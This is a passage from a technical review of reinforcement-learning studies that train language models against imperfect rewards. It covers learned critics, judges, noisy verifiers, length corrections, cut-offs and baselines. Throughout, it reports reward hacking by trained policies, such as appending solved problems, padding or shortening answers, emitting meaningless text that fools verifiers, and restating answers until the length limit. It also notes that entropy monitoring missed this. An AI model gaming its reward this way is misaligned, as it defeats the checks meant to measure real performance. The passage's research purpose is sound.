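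Gupta and Joshi also used Math-Shepherd to check whether the policy's reasoning had improved. The policy trained on the stronger scorer's step scores averaged 0.51 from that scorer but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. A second policy, trained mostly on verifier rewards, averaged 0.20 from the same scorer and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd. Both policies solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so accuracy couldn't distinguish them. The first policy had mostly learned to produce what its scorer rewards, such as a tidy step-by-step layout. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding from another study, in which 43% of the reward gained by training on step scores disappeared when the researchers rephrased the responses.

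*ScalePRM* (2025) describes more complete failures. Its reward models were trained without known answers, and each scored the response as a whole. Two of them gave the maximum reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero. The policy had learned to follow its attempt at the given problem with a different, already solved problem, and the reward models scored the response highly because of the addition. Training with a third, an outcome reward model, went smoothly for about 400 steps and then suddenly collapsed. When the reward was later changed to take account of individual steps, one of the step-based models trained a better policy than known answers did.

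Including the true reward in training doesn't always prevent exploitation. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents on the sum of an outcome reward and a judge's scores for individual steps. After update 30, the step scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell. By the end, 44.1% of attempts ran out of room before delivering a video, compared with 0.3% for agents trained on the outcome reward alone.

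Accuracy can also fall when the scores are sound. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored each step by sampling completions and checking them with a verifier, so no learned model was involved. Adding these scores to the usual reward with a small weight made little difference, but with a large weight, final accuracy was 12.4 points lower than with the usual reward alone. The updates from the step scores still pointed almost exactly in the direction that a separate estimate gave for raising accuracy. But the policy had moved about 30 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as it did with the small weight. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the policy has found a mistake in the score, because the policy may just have moved too far.

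### Cheap judges that worked

Training with an imperfect judge often produces a good policy. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for meeting them or penalties for faults. A language model judged the response against each criterion, and the weighted total became the reward. The study compared up to 12 judges in each setting, and three stronger models then scored the trained policies.

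Policies trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as judge scored, on average, 1 point below those trained with the best judge tested. They achieved 95% of the available improvement, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the stronger models. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, which makes it look somewhat better than it should. A simpler rule, choosing the cheapest judge that agreed with the stronger models at least 80% of the time, gave an average gap of 2.7 points. In the worst case, on a set of medical questions, the gap was 6.2 points and the policy achieved less than half of the available improvement.

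The weakest judge made the smallest policy worse than it was before training, although it still improved the largest one on hard medical questions. Judges with similar agreement could also lead to opposite results. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The 8-billion-parameter policy improved with Gemma as its judge, but it collapsed and scored below its starting point with Qwen3 8B, an untrained copy of itself.

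Rubrics may make exploitation harder. The medical questions had about 12 criteria each, so a trick that works on one criterion earns only part of the reward. A critic, by contrast, gives a single overall score without written criteria. The evaluation could also miss some exploitation, because the three stronger models are language models too. A policy that exploited an error they shared with the training judge would have appeared to improve.

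### Leaky tests that did little damage

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied false positives that occur naturally in programming tests. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang trained one group of policies with these original tests as the reward and another with about 105 newer tests per problem. Both groups used the same 250 problems, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and five random seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps. Before the experiment, Zhang fixed the main comparison and set the threshold for a meaningful loss at 1.5 points.

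The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the newer ones. On held-out problems, the policies trained with them did only 0.20 points worse, with an upper bound of 0.75 points at 95% confidence. The loss also stayed below the threshold in two other model families. Some of the extra reward did go to mistakes, and an audit confirmed that about 48% of the false positives were wrong programs. Many of the others were acceptable programs that a faulty newer test had rejected.

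The policies didn't learn to produce more of these errors. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and doubling the length of training didn't increase them. For most of the recurring errors that Zhang checked, the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so the tests were rewarding existing errors rather than leading the policy to new ones.

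The one sign of harm was that policies trained with the original tests ended up 1.6 points behind on held-out problems whose original tests were weak. Zhang found this after looking at the data, and it didn't clearly recur in the other model families. All the models were small, and the reward was a fixed set of tests instead of a learned score.

### What separates the harmless cases from the collapses

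In Zhang's experiment, each error was specific to one problem. A wrong program that passes three weak tests for one problem is usually useless for the next, so the policy couldn't learn a habit that raised its reward on every problem. By contrast, RFPO's critic gave shorter responses higher scores on almost any question, and meaningless text could fool the fine-tuned verifier on any question. This fits the multiplication experiments described earlier, in which shared errors did far more damage than scattered ones.

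The damage also depends on how much of the task the policy abandons to get the reward. A program usually has to solve much of the problem to pass even three tests. A policy that shortens its responses by 73% loses much of the reasoning that led to correct answers, and one that submits meaningless text doesn't attempt the problem.

A judge's accuracy before training is a weaker guide. It can identify very poor judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But accuracy can mislead between those two levels or on other tasks, as the two medical judges with similar F1 scores show.

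Exploitation also depends heavily on chance. In one experiment in the survey, a policy trained on a language-model judge's yes-or-no verdicts collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed. In another, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and the policy exploited six of them, the first after 68 steps and the last after 478.

A few stable runs are therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is safe. RFPO's three main runs, which used the length-corrected score and a cut-off, didn't collapse. But if each run had a 63% chance of collapse, all three would still be stable about 5% of the time, so these results can't rule out a collapse rate much below 63%. The runs also had the same recorded seed settings and ended before step 400, which is around when the outcome reward model in *ScalePRM* failed, although steps aren't equivalent across set-ups.

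## Recalibrating the critic's score

In RFPO's main runs, Li and colleagues turn the critic's forecast at the last token into a reward with this rule:

reward = 1 if v − b(length) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here v is the forecast, b(length) is the length correction and τ is the cut-off. The correction targets the length bias that the policy exploited in the raw-score run. The cut-off limits the reward the policy can get from any remaining bias. Li and colleagues fit both on labelled responses before training and then leave them unchanged.

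### Fitting the length correction

The fit uses 512 responses that the starting policy wrote under the 5,120-token limit, 53.5% of them correct. Li and colleagues sort these into ten equal groups by length. For each group, they take the average score of its correct responses and subtract the average score of all correct responses. They do the same for the incorrect responses, and b for that group is the mean of the two differences.

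Correcting the scores of correct and incorrect responses separately can remove the critic's length bias without hiding that long responses are wrong more often. Suppose 90 of 100 short responses and 20 of 100 long ones are correct, and the critic scores every long response 0.20 lower than a short one with the same outcome.

| | Number | Raw score | Corrected, outcomes pooled | Corrected, outcomes separate |
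|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Short, incorrect | 10 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| Long, correct | 20 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Long, incorrect | 80 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

If we pool the outcomes, short responses average 0.84 and long ones 0.22. To remove that whole difference, we subtract 0.31 from each short response's score and add 0.31 to each long one's. But only 0.20 of the 0.62 difference was bias. After the correction, a long response scores 0.42 more than a short one with the same outcome, which rewards the policy for padding its answers.

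If we average correct and incorrect responses separately, short correct responses score 0.036 above the average for correct responses, and short incorrect ones score 0.178 above the average for incorrect responses. The mean of these two differences gives b = 0.107 for short responses. The same calculation gives b = −0.093 for long ones. Subtracting b removes the bias exactly and leaves the 0.60 gap between correct and incorrect responses unchanged.

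An earlier method, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), fits a smooth curve to reward and length across all outputs. It needs no labels, but because it uses only reward and length, it can't separate bias from a real link between length and quality.

RFPO's correction is less exact on real scores, because the bias differs between correct and incorrect responses and b is a compromise between them. After the correction, the correlation between score and length weakened from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct responses. Among incorrect ones it changed sign, from −0.32 to +0.22, so longer wrong answers now tend to score higher than shorter ones. AUC fell slightly, from 0.959 to 0.941.

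Some of the estimates also use very little data. Each group contains about 51 responses, and in a larger sample, 92% of the shortest tenth were correct, so the shortest group probably has only about four incorrect responses. Those four determine half of the group's correction.

### Setting the cut-off

Li and colleagues set τ to 0.5215 so that 53.5% of the 512 responses earn a reward, matching the share that are correct. For a response of 3,884 tokens, b is 0.024. If the critic scores that response 0.54, the corrected score is 0.516, which is below τ, so the reward is 0. A score of 0.55 becomes 0.526, and the reward is 1.

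The rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of the 512 responses, leaving about 34 errors. The rule and the verifier accepted the same share of responses, so the errors must split evenly, with about 17 incorrect responses rewarded and 17 correct ones rejected. This gives a false positive rate of about 7% and a false negative rate of about 6%. These rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from the same responses that Li and colleagues used to fit the rule. Like overall AUC, they also partly reflect the critic's ability to recognise hard questions.

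The cut-off isn't enough without the length correction. In a 100-step run that rewarded any raw score above 0.6, responses became 20% shorter and held-out accuracy fell by about 4 points. A response just below the cut-off could still cross it by being shorter.

### Removing the cut-off

Li and colleagues also tried keeping the length correction but using the corrected score itself as the reward. They refitted the correction on 12,046 finished responses, which gave values from +0.108 for the shortest tenth to −0.129 for the longest. One run used the full correction and another used none. Two more used a weaker version that stayed constant beyond 2,828 tokens in one run and 3,558 in the other.

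They measured the strength of each correction by its spread across the eight responses to a question, as a percentage of the average score gap between correct and incorrect responses. That gap was 0.256, so a strength of 56% means a spread of about 0.14.

| Strength of correction | Steps | Peak accuracy on AIME 2026 | Final accuracy | Change in response length | Responses that hit the limit at the end |
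|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% | 5% |
| 16% | 141 | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% | 23% |
| 34% | 220 | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% | 26% |
| 56% | 257 | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% | 97% |

Stronger corrections produced longer responses. By interpolation, a strength of about 20% might have kept length steady, but the runs on either side of that value gained little accuracy. Accuracy fell from its peak in all four runs, and three ended below the starting policy's 21.2%.

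The peak of 29.2% is the highest AIME 2026 score in the study, above the 25.0% that PPO reached with a verifier. The test has 30 problems with eight answers to each, so the difference is 10 correct answers out of 240. The peak is also the best of about 26 noisy evaluations. Li and colleagues estimate that it would be 25.7% without this selection effect, compared with 21.4% to 22.7% for the runs with a cut-off. A variant with a different baseline peaked at 28.3%, so the gain is probably real.

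The cause of the improvement is less clear. Responses were also getting longer, and the tests allowed 12,288 tokens, so the policy may have improved partly by reasoning for longer. Still, the result suggests that the critic's graded score contains useful information that a cut-off discards.

### How the strongest run declined

Li and colleagues inspected 256 training responses at several points in the run with the full correction.

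| | Step 1 | Step 110 (peak) | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times a response states its answer | 1.8 | 4.1 | 67.9 |
| Boxed answers per response | 1.6 | 1.8 | 34.9 |
| Responses that never end their reasoning | 25% | 36% | 91% |
| Average length in tokens | 3,812 | 4,556 | 5,107 |
| Accuracy on training questions | 43.0% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| Critic's average raw score minus success rate | −0.037 | −0.060 | +0.049 |
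| Entropy | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.312 |

The policy had learned to reach an answer and then keep restating it until it hit the output length limit. Two common warning signs did not reveal this. Entropy, which measures how random the policy's output is, hardly changed, and the critic's average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout. Accuracy on the training questions was also higher at step 250 than at the start, though accuracy on AIME had by then fallen by almost half from its peak.

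The length correction may have encouraged the restating. Subtracting a negative b adds to the reward, so the longest responses received 0.237 more from the correction than the shortest ones, nearly as much as the average score gap between correct and incorrect responses. The correction was meant to offset the critic's lower scores for long responses, many of which were long because the policy was struggling. A policy that finds an answer and then repeats it may get the bonus for length without the lower score.

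By the end, the policy's responses were also unlike those the critic had trained on. Between steps 80 and 250, the share that finished within the limit fell from 36% to 2%, and the critic's overall AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.932. This was the only significant decline in ranking that Li and colleagues found in the runs they tested for it.

Li and colleagues suggest using restatement as a signal to stop training. It needs no labels, and it tracked held-out accuracy more closely than length did (correlations of −0.87 and −0.51). Restatements had already more than doubled by the time accuracy peaked. But they identified this signal after the failure, from a single run. The run with a strength of 16% also lost some accuracy, yet its restatements rose only from 1.9 to 2.6. Exact repetition would have been a poor signal, because copied passages never made up more than 1% of the text.

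### What a cut-off does to an overrated answer

In the three-answer example, the critic scores correct answers 0.90, ordinary wrong ones 0.20 and odd wrong ones 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.5, correct answers and odd wrong answers both get a reward of 1. The table gives each answer's advantage in the first update.

| | Share of answers | Advantage with the raw score | Advantage with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
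| Correct | 30% | +0.48 | +0.69 |
| Ordinary wrong | 69% | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| Odd wrong | 1% | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The cut-off removes the odd answer's lead over the correct one, but the odd answer still receives a full reward. In this first update, its advantage is larger than with the raw score.

The cut-off helps later, once the ordinary wrong answers are gone. At that point, an odd answer still has an advantage of about +0.05 with the raw score, so training keeps replacing correct answers with odd ones. With the cut-off, correct and odd answers both have an advantage of zero, so this replacement stops, although leakage could make odd answers more common before then.

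A cut-off can also preserve errors that training on the raw score would remove. If the critic scored the odd answer 0.85, a policy trained on the raw score would eventually drop it in favour of the correct answer, which scores 0.90. With the cut-off, both answers get a reward of 1, so the policy keeps giving the odd answer about 3% of the time. The cut-off therefore limits the damage from the critic's ranking errors, but loses some accuracy when the ranking is correct.

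*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar benefit from coarser scores. Its training reward included a reward model's score, sorted into a few broad bands. Replacing the bands with the exact score lowered the average in-domain test result from 34.53 to 32.34, about as much as removing the reward model. The paper attributes the drop to the policy exploiting small score differences late in training.

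### Results with the cut-off

RFPO's three main runs used a length correction of 91% strength, stronger than in any run without a cut-off, yet response length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Li and colleagues tested the model from one of these runs after 300 steps on four sets of questions, having it answer each question 16 times.

| | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
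|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.7% | 21.0% | 71.4% | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| PPO with a verifier | 25.2% | 21.7% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 41.8% |
| RFPO | 25.4% | 21.7% | 70.0% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that RFPO matches supervised PPO. The results are consistent with that, but the test is weak because the verifier raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 for RFPO. Random variation in the policy's answers gives each average a standard error of up to about 0.85 points, and the difference between two averages a standard error of up to about 1.2. The results therefore can't distinguish RFPO from PPO or clearly show that RFPO improved on the starting policy.

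Other measurements from the same runs are less favourable to RFPO. Over the last ten evaluations of each run, the three RFPO runs averaged 22.1% on AIME 2026 and 72.3% on AMC 2023, compared with 22.5% and 74.7% for PPO. The starting policy scored 21.2% and 73.6% in a single evaluation, so by this measure RFPO gained about a point on AIME and lost about a point on AMC. On the training questions, PPO's success rate rose 3.6 points, from 52.2% to 55.8%, while RFPO's rose only 1 or 2.

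Results are mixed when the policy gets several attempts at each problem. Over the same final evaluations, RFPO's estimated chance of solving an AIME 2026 problem at least once in eight attempts was 37.2%, compared with 34.4% for PPO. In the separate test at step 300, with 16 attempts per problem, RFPO solved three fewer of the 30 problems than PPO.

RFPO did better under a limit of 4,096 tokens, which left about half of the training responses unfinished. Its average accuracy on AIME 2026 and AMC 2023 during training was 47.6%, compared with 46.6% for PPO under the same limit, and it used 264 GPU-hours instead of 327. These results come from one run of each method, and PPO with the longer limit still did best, at 48.3%. Li and colleagues also had to recalibrate for the new limit. The refitted length correction was too weak, so they multiplied it by 1.7 to give similar scores to short and long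 responses with the same outcome.

The study has no control run with an uninformative reward, which would show how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the critic. Such a control matters because RFPO's policy is a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test problems. RFPO's policy had been through 700 steps of reinforcement learning, so it may have had less to gain from a random reward.

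The runs were stable, unlike those with the raw score, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the critic can replace a verifier when the model has much more to learn. They trained one model, with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics questions only. Starting from an earlier policy, with more room to improve, would be a better test.

### Drift in the cut-off

At the start of RFPO's main runs, the share of responses that earned a reward was 0.5 to 1.0 points higher than the share that were correct. By step 300, this gap had grown to between 4.5 and 5.4 points. The policy's average reward had risen by roughly 5 or 6 points, but the share of correct responses had risen by only 1 or 2.

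The gap equals the share of responses wrongly rewarded minus the share wrongly rejected. In the calibration sample, the rule wrongly rejected about 3% of all responses. If that share stayed constant, the share wrongly rewarded roughly doubled, from about 4% to about 8%.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the cut-off because the critic's ranking held steady over the same period. The cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect responses moved between 0.33 and 0.64 in the stable runs, while the cut-off in use, τ, stayed at 0.5215. Training favours responses that the critic scores highly, including those it overrates, so over time more incorrect responses score above a fixed cut-off.

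A developer could refit τ during training by checking another sample of responses. With 512 responses, the estimated gap would have a standard error of a little over 1 point, small enough to detect a drift of 5 points. Refitting would correct how many responses earn a reward, but not the order in which the critic ranks them. Refitting also requires labels for questions like those in training.

### Correcting for estimated error rates

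Another approach is to tolerate some wrong rewards and adjust the updates for how often false positives and false negatives occur. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two such corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. For both, they assume that errors are random, with a false positive rate ρ⁺ and a false negative rate ρ⁻.

The backward correction replaces each observed reward with

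corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ⁺) ÷ J, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

The recalibrated score equals the true reward on average. For a reward model with ρ⁺ = 0.216 and ρ⁻ = 0.324, J = 0.46, so an accepted response gets a reward of about 1.70 and a rejected one about −0.47. A correct response is accepted 67.6% of the time, so its average reward is 0.676 × 1.70 − 0.324 × 0.47 ≈ 1. The same calculation gives 0 for an incorrect response. As J shrinks, the two possible rewards move further apart and the updates become noisier.

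The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It aims to point the average update in the right direction without restoring its size. The following weights do this:

weight = ρ⁻ for an accepted response, and ρ⁻ − 1 for a rejected one

For a correct response, the average weight is (1 − ρ⁻) × ρ⁻ + ρ⁻ × (ρ⁻ − 1), which is 0. For an incorrect response it is −J. On average, the weights therefore shift probability from incorrect responses to correct ones. These weights equal the observed reward minus a fixed baseline of 1 − ρ⁻, so they don't grow when J is small.

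The false negative rate is also easier to estimate during training when a rule-based checker supplies the reward. Cai and colleagues send about 10% of the responses that the checker rejects to a small language model to look for correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% in a test with false negatives caused by formatting. With real verifiers, the gain over the rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

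### Gains with real reward models

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, applied the backward correction to learned reward models, whose scores they converted to 1 or 0. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the labelled questions (about 1,494 for GSM8K). They altered half of the correct answers, by changing numbers or adding bugs to programs, and recorded how often the reward model misjudged the altered answers and the unaltered ones. They then trained on the remaining questions using only the reward model.

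GRPO needs a further change because it rescales rewards within each group, which cancels the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues ran most of their tests on Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Task | Policy | Reward model | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
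| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Programming (APPS) | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Programming (APPS) | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but the correction does less than its derivation suggests. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all questions, so when Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, ρ⁺ cancels and the correction divides every advantage by the same J. It doesn't identify which responses the reward model misjudged. With AceMath-7B-RM, the division makes each advantage 1.7 times as large, which weakens the objective's KL penalty relative to the reward. A developer could get the same objective without estimating error rates, by scaling up the reward or by weakening the KL penalty and taking larger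 steps.

For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues replace the standard deviation of the observed rewards with an estimate of what it would be without errors. This raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K by 2.7 points with one reward model and 2.8 with the other. They also tested a version that corrects the rewards but keeps the usual division. They argue that this version should behave just like uncorrected GRPO, but its accuracy was 3.7 points lower with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. If these differences reflect variation between runs, the gains from the full correction could also be partly due to chance.

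The estimated rates may not fit the policy's own mistakes either. Changing a number at random often makes a solution contradict itself, while a policy's real errors can be much more convincing. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) uses a similar technique to audit verifiers that compare answers with a known one. It changes the meaning of a correct answer, so any verifier that accepts the result has produced a false positive. This proves that an error exists without human judgement, but the error rate on constructed answers can differ from the rate on responses a policy writes during training.

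### Labels that follow the model's own mistakes

Error-rate corrections fail when the same wrong answer earns the reward every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics questions whose stored answers were the model's own wrong answers. They started with a dataset from an earlier study, found that about 16% of its supposedly incorrect answers were correct, and removed those, which left 12,769 questions.

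Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction and four other changes to GRPO on data with wrong labels for half of the questions. They gave the forward correction the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. None of the five methods consistently beat ordinary GRPO on the same labels, and all were 3.1 to 7.3 points less accurate than GRPO with correct labels.

For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 15, but the stored answer is 12 and the model often answers 12. Responses that reach 12 earn a reward and those that reach 15 earn nothing, so training on this question pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The backward correction rescales the rewards and the forward correction shifts them, but neither makes 15 score higher than 12.

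Training also reinforces these labels quickly, because the policy already tends to produce them. When all the labels were wrong, average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, but test accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower.

The forward correction also failed on errors that people had made. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples with ordinary GRPO were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the repaired ones. With the forward correction, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3 points.

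A frozen critic's errors resemble these wrong labels more than they resemble random noise. If the critic overrates a mistake that the policy often makes on some question, it will reward that mistake every time. RFPO's critic had low error rates in the calibration sample, with a J of about 0.87, so the backward correction would multiply its advantages by only 1.15, and the critic would still reward such mistakes. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either correction on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. Estimating separate error rates for each question could show where the critic favours wrong answers over correct ones, but this requires known answers, which unlabelled questions lack.

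## Subtracting a baseline

If a critic overrates every response to a question by the same amount, the error doesn't favor any response over another. Subtracting a baseline removes this shared error from the updates, but it leaves errors that differ between responses to the same question.

### Why a baseline can be wrong

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters, on average, in the direction

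average over responses of (reward − b) × ∇log π(response)

Here b is the baseline, π(response) is the probability that the policy writes the response, and ∇log π(response) is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. If b doesn't depend on which response the policy happened to write, its total contribution is −b times the average of ∇log π. That average is zero:

Σ π × ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π) = ∇1 = 0

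The first step holds because ∇log π equals ∇π ÷ π, and the last because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly half the time, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the correct answer. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for the correct answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. If a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the baseline is 0.5, either answer moves the parameter by +0.25. If a poor critic supplies a baseline of 0.9 instead, a correct answer moves the parameter by +0.05 and a wrong one by +0.45. The average is still +0.25, so the critic's error only makes the updates noisier.

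Now suppose the critic supplies the reward and scores the correct answer 0.7 and the wrong one 0.9. The average update is −0.05 for any baseline, so training favours the wrong answer.

The baseline can vary by question and by token, as long as it doesn't depend on the token being scored. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) use this freedom in *Le Critique* to give the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the known answer. In all four of their comparisons on reasoning tasks, the policy earned more reward than with an ordinary critic. The extra information could help only by reducing noise, because the reward still came from outside the critic.

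The guarantee fails in some common set-ups. If the GAE setting λ is below 1, each advantage includes some of the critic's later forecasts, which depend on the token, so their errors can bias the update. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the guarantee also fails when a developer trains on responses from a slightly different policy and clips the weights that correct for the difference. RFPO largely avoids both problems because it sets λ to 1 and makes one update per batch, so PPO's clipping never takes effect.

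### Four responses to one question

The example below uses GRPO's group-mean baseline. One response is correct and three are wrong, and the critic's raw scores are the rewards.

| Critic's error | | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Score | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Advantage | +0.40 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| All four overrated by 0.30 | Score | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
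| | Advantage | +0.40 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Only D overrated by 0.30 | Score | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| | Advantage | +0.325 | −0.075 | −0.275 | +0.025 |

The shared overestimate raises the group mean by 0.30, so subtracting the mean removes it. When the critic overrates only D, the mean rises by 0.075. D's advantage is still 0.225 too high, enough to make it positive for a wrong answer, and the other three advantages are each 0.075 too low. A larger group doesn't help, because with eight responses D's advantage would be 0.26 too high.

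The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it isn't strictly independent of the response. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that, compared with using the mean of the other responses, this only multiplies every advantage by a constant, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a further distortion in groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses. If a policy solves a question 10% of the time, such groups of eight average a 17.6% success rate, so their correct responses get too little credit. Groups that are all right or all wrong contribute nothing to the update, but when we count them too, the distortion disappears apart from the factor of 7/8.

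### One critic as both reward and baseline

When the same critic provides both the baseline and the continuous reward, a token's advantage is the critic's final score minus its forecast just before that token. An error that stays constant throughout the response therefore cancels exactly. If the critic overrates a question by 0.2 throughout, both numbers are 0.2 too high and the advantage is unaffected.

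Subtracting a baseline doesn't cancel an error that appears partway through a response. Suppose the critic's forecast is 0.4 until the policy writes a confident phrase, then rises to 0.7 and stays there, although the real chance of success is still 0.4. The phrase and all the text before it get an advantage of +0.3, and the text after it gets zero. Over many responses, the credit for the earlier text averages out unless that text makes the phrase more likely, but the credit for the phrase remains, so the policy learns to use it.

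Using the critic for the baseline as well therefore doesn't make its score a safer reward. The average update is the same as with any other valid baseline, and it pushes the policy towards a higher final score. In RFPO's main runs the reward is 0 or 1, so even an error that lasts throughout the response no longer cancels exactly. The error only adds noise through the baseline, but it can also change which responses get a reward of 1.

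### How much cancels, and what the cut-off brings back

Even when Li and colleagues let the critic score responses up to the full limit of 5,120 tokens, differences between questions accounted for 90.4% of the variance in its scores. Subtracting each question's average score would remove all of that variance, including any mistakes the critic makes about how hard a question is.

The remaining 9.6% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation about 31% as large as the original. It includes everything the critic can use to choose between responses to the same question, along with errors such as its bias towards short responses, so removing 90% of the variance doesn't remove 90% of the harmful error.

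RFPO compares every score with the same cut-off, about 0.52, before it subtracts a baseline. Errors that the group mean would have cancelled can therefore still affect the advantages. In the four-response example, ignoring the length correction, only A passes the cut-off without critic error. If the critic overrates all four responses by 0.30, B also passes, with a score of 0.60. With a group-mean baseline, A and B would both get an advantage of +0.5, although B is wrong. The cut-off also removes an error that the group mean leaves in place. If the critic overrates only D, D's score of 0.40 is still too low to earn a reward.

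Shared errors do the most harm on questions whose scores lie near the cut-off. If an error pushes every response to a question to the same side of the cut-off, they all earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that question. A separate cut-off for each question, such as the average score of its responses, would cancel shared errors, but it would also reward some responses when all of them are wrong.

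### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can turn a tiny error into a full-sized update. Suppose all four responses are wrong and the critic scores them 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. The standard deviation is about 0.009, so the last response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. With a verifier, a single correct response among four would get the same advantage. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, only the sign of the difference in reward matters.

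Rewards of 0 and 1 limit this effect. A group of eight with both rewards has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most about 1.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains language models to make recommendations, shows that fractional rewards have no such limit. In one of its runs with fractional rewards, the KL divergence jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally when the reward included a length control, so the paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

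Li and colleagues tried GRPO-style advantages with their continuous reward and full length correction. The table compares that run with the matching run that used the critic as the baseline.

| | Critic as baseline | Group mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Peak accuracy on AIME 2026 | 29.2% | 28.3% |
| Final accuracy on AIME 2026 | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Best average over AIME and AMC | Step 110 (16.3 hours) | Step 40 (5.5 hours) |
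| Over 90% of responses hit the length limit | From step 231 | From step 150 |

The group-relative run reached a similar peak in about a third of the time but failed sooner. Its length correction depends on each response's own length, so subtracting the group mean doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues add that dividing by the standard deviation increases the correction's share of the advantage.

The division scales every advantage in a group equally, so it can't change their proportions. It probably matters because it gives more weight to groups whose responses have similar scores, such as those in which every response is correct. In those groups, length may account for much of the difference in reward. A run with the group mean but no division would test this explanation. With only one run of each kind, some of the difference in timing could also be due to chance.

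### Subtracting the score of a reference response

A developer can also cancel errors shared across responses to the same prompt by comparing each response's score with the scores of reference responses. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled up to five responses to each prompt from the starting policy and scored them with the reward model. During PPO training, they subtracted the average of these scores from each new response's score.

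They used a separate reward model to compare the resulting 7-billion-parameter policies with ones trained by ordinary PPO. With five references, it rated the new policy's response higher for at least 74.0% of summaries in every setting they tried, but for only 54.4% of dialogue prompts and 51.8% of safety prompts. With one reference, the figure for dialogue was 49.2%.

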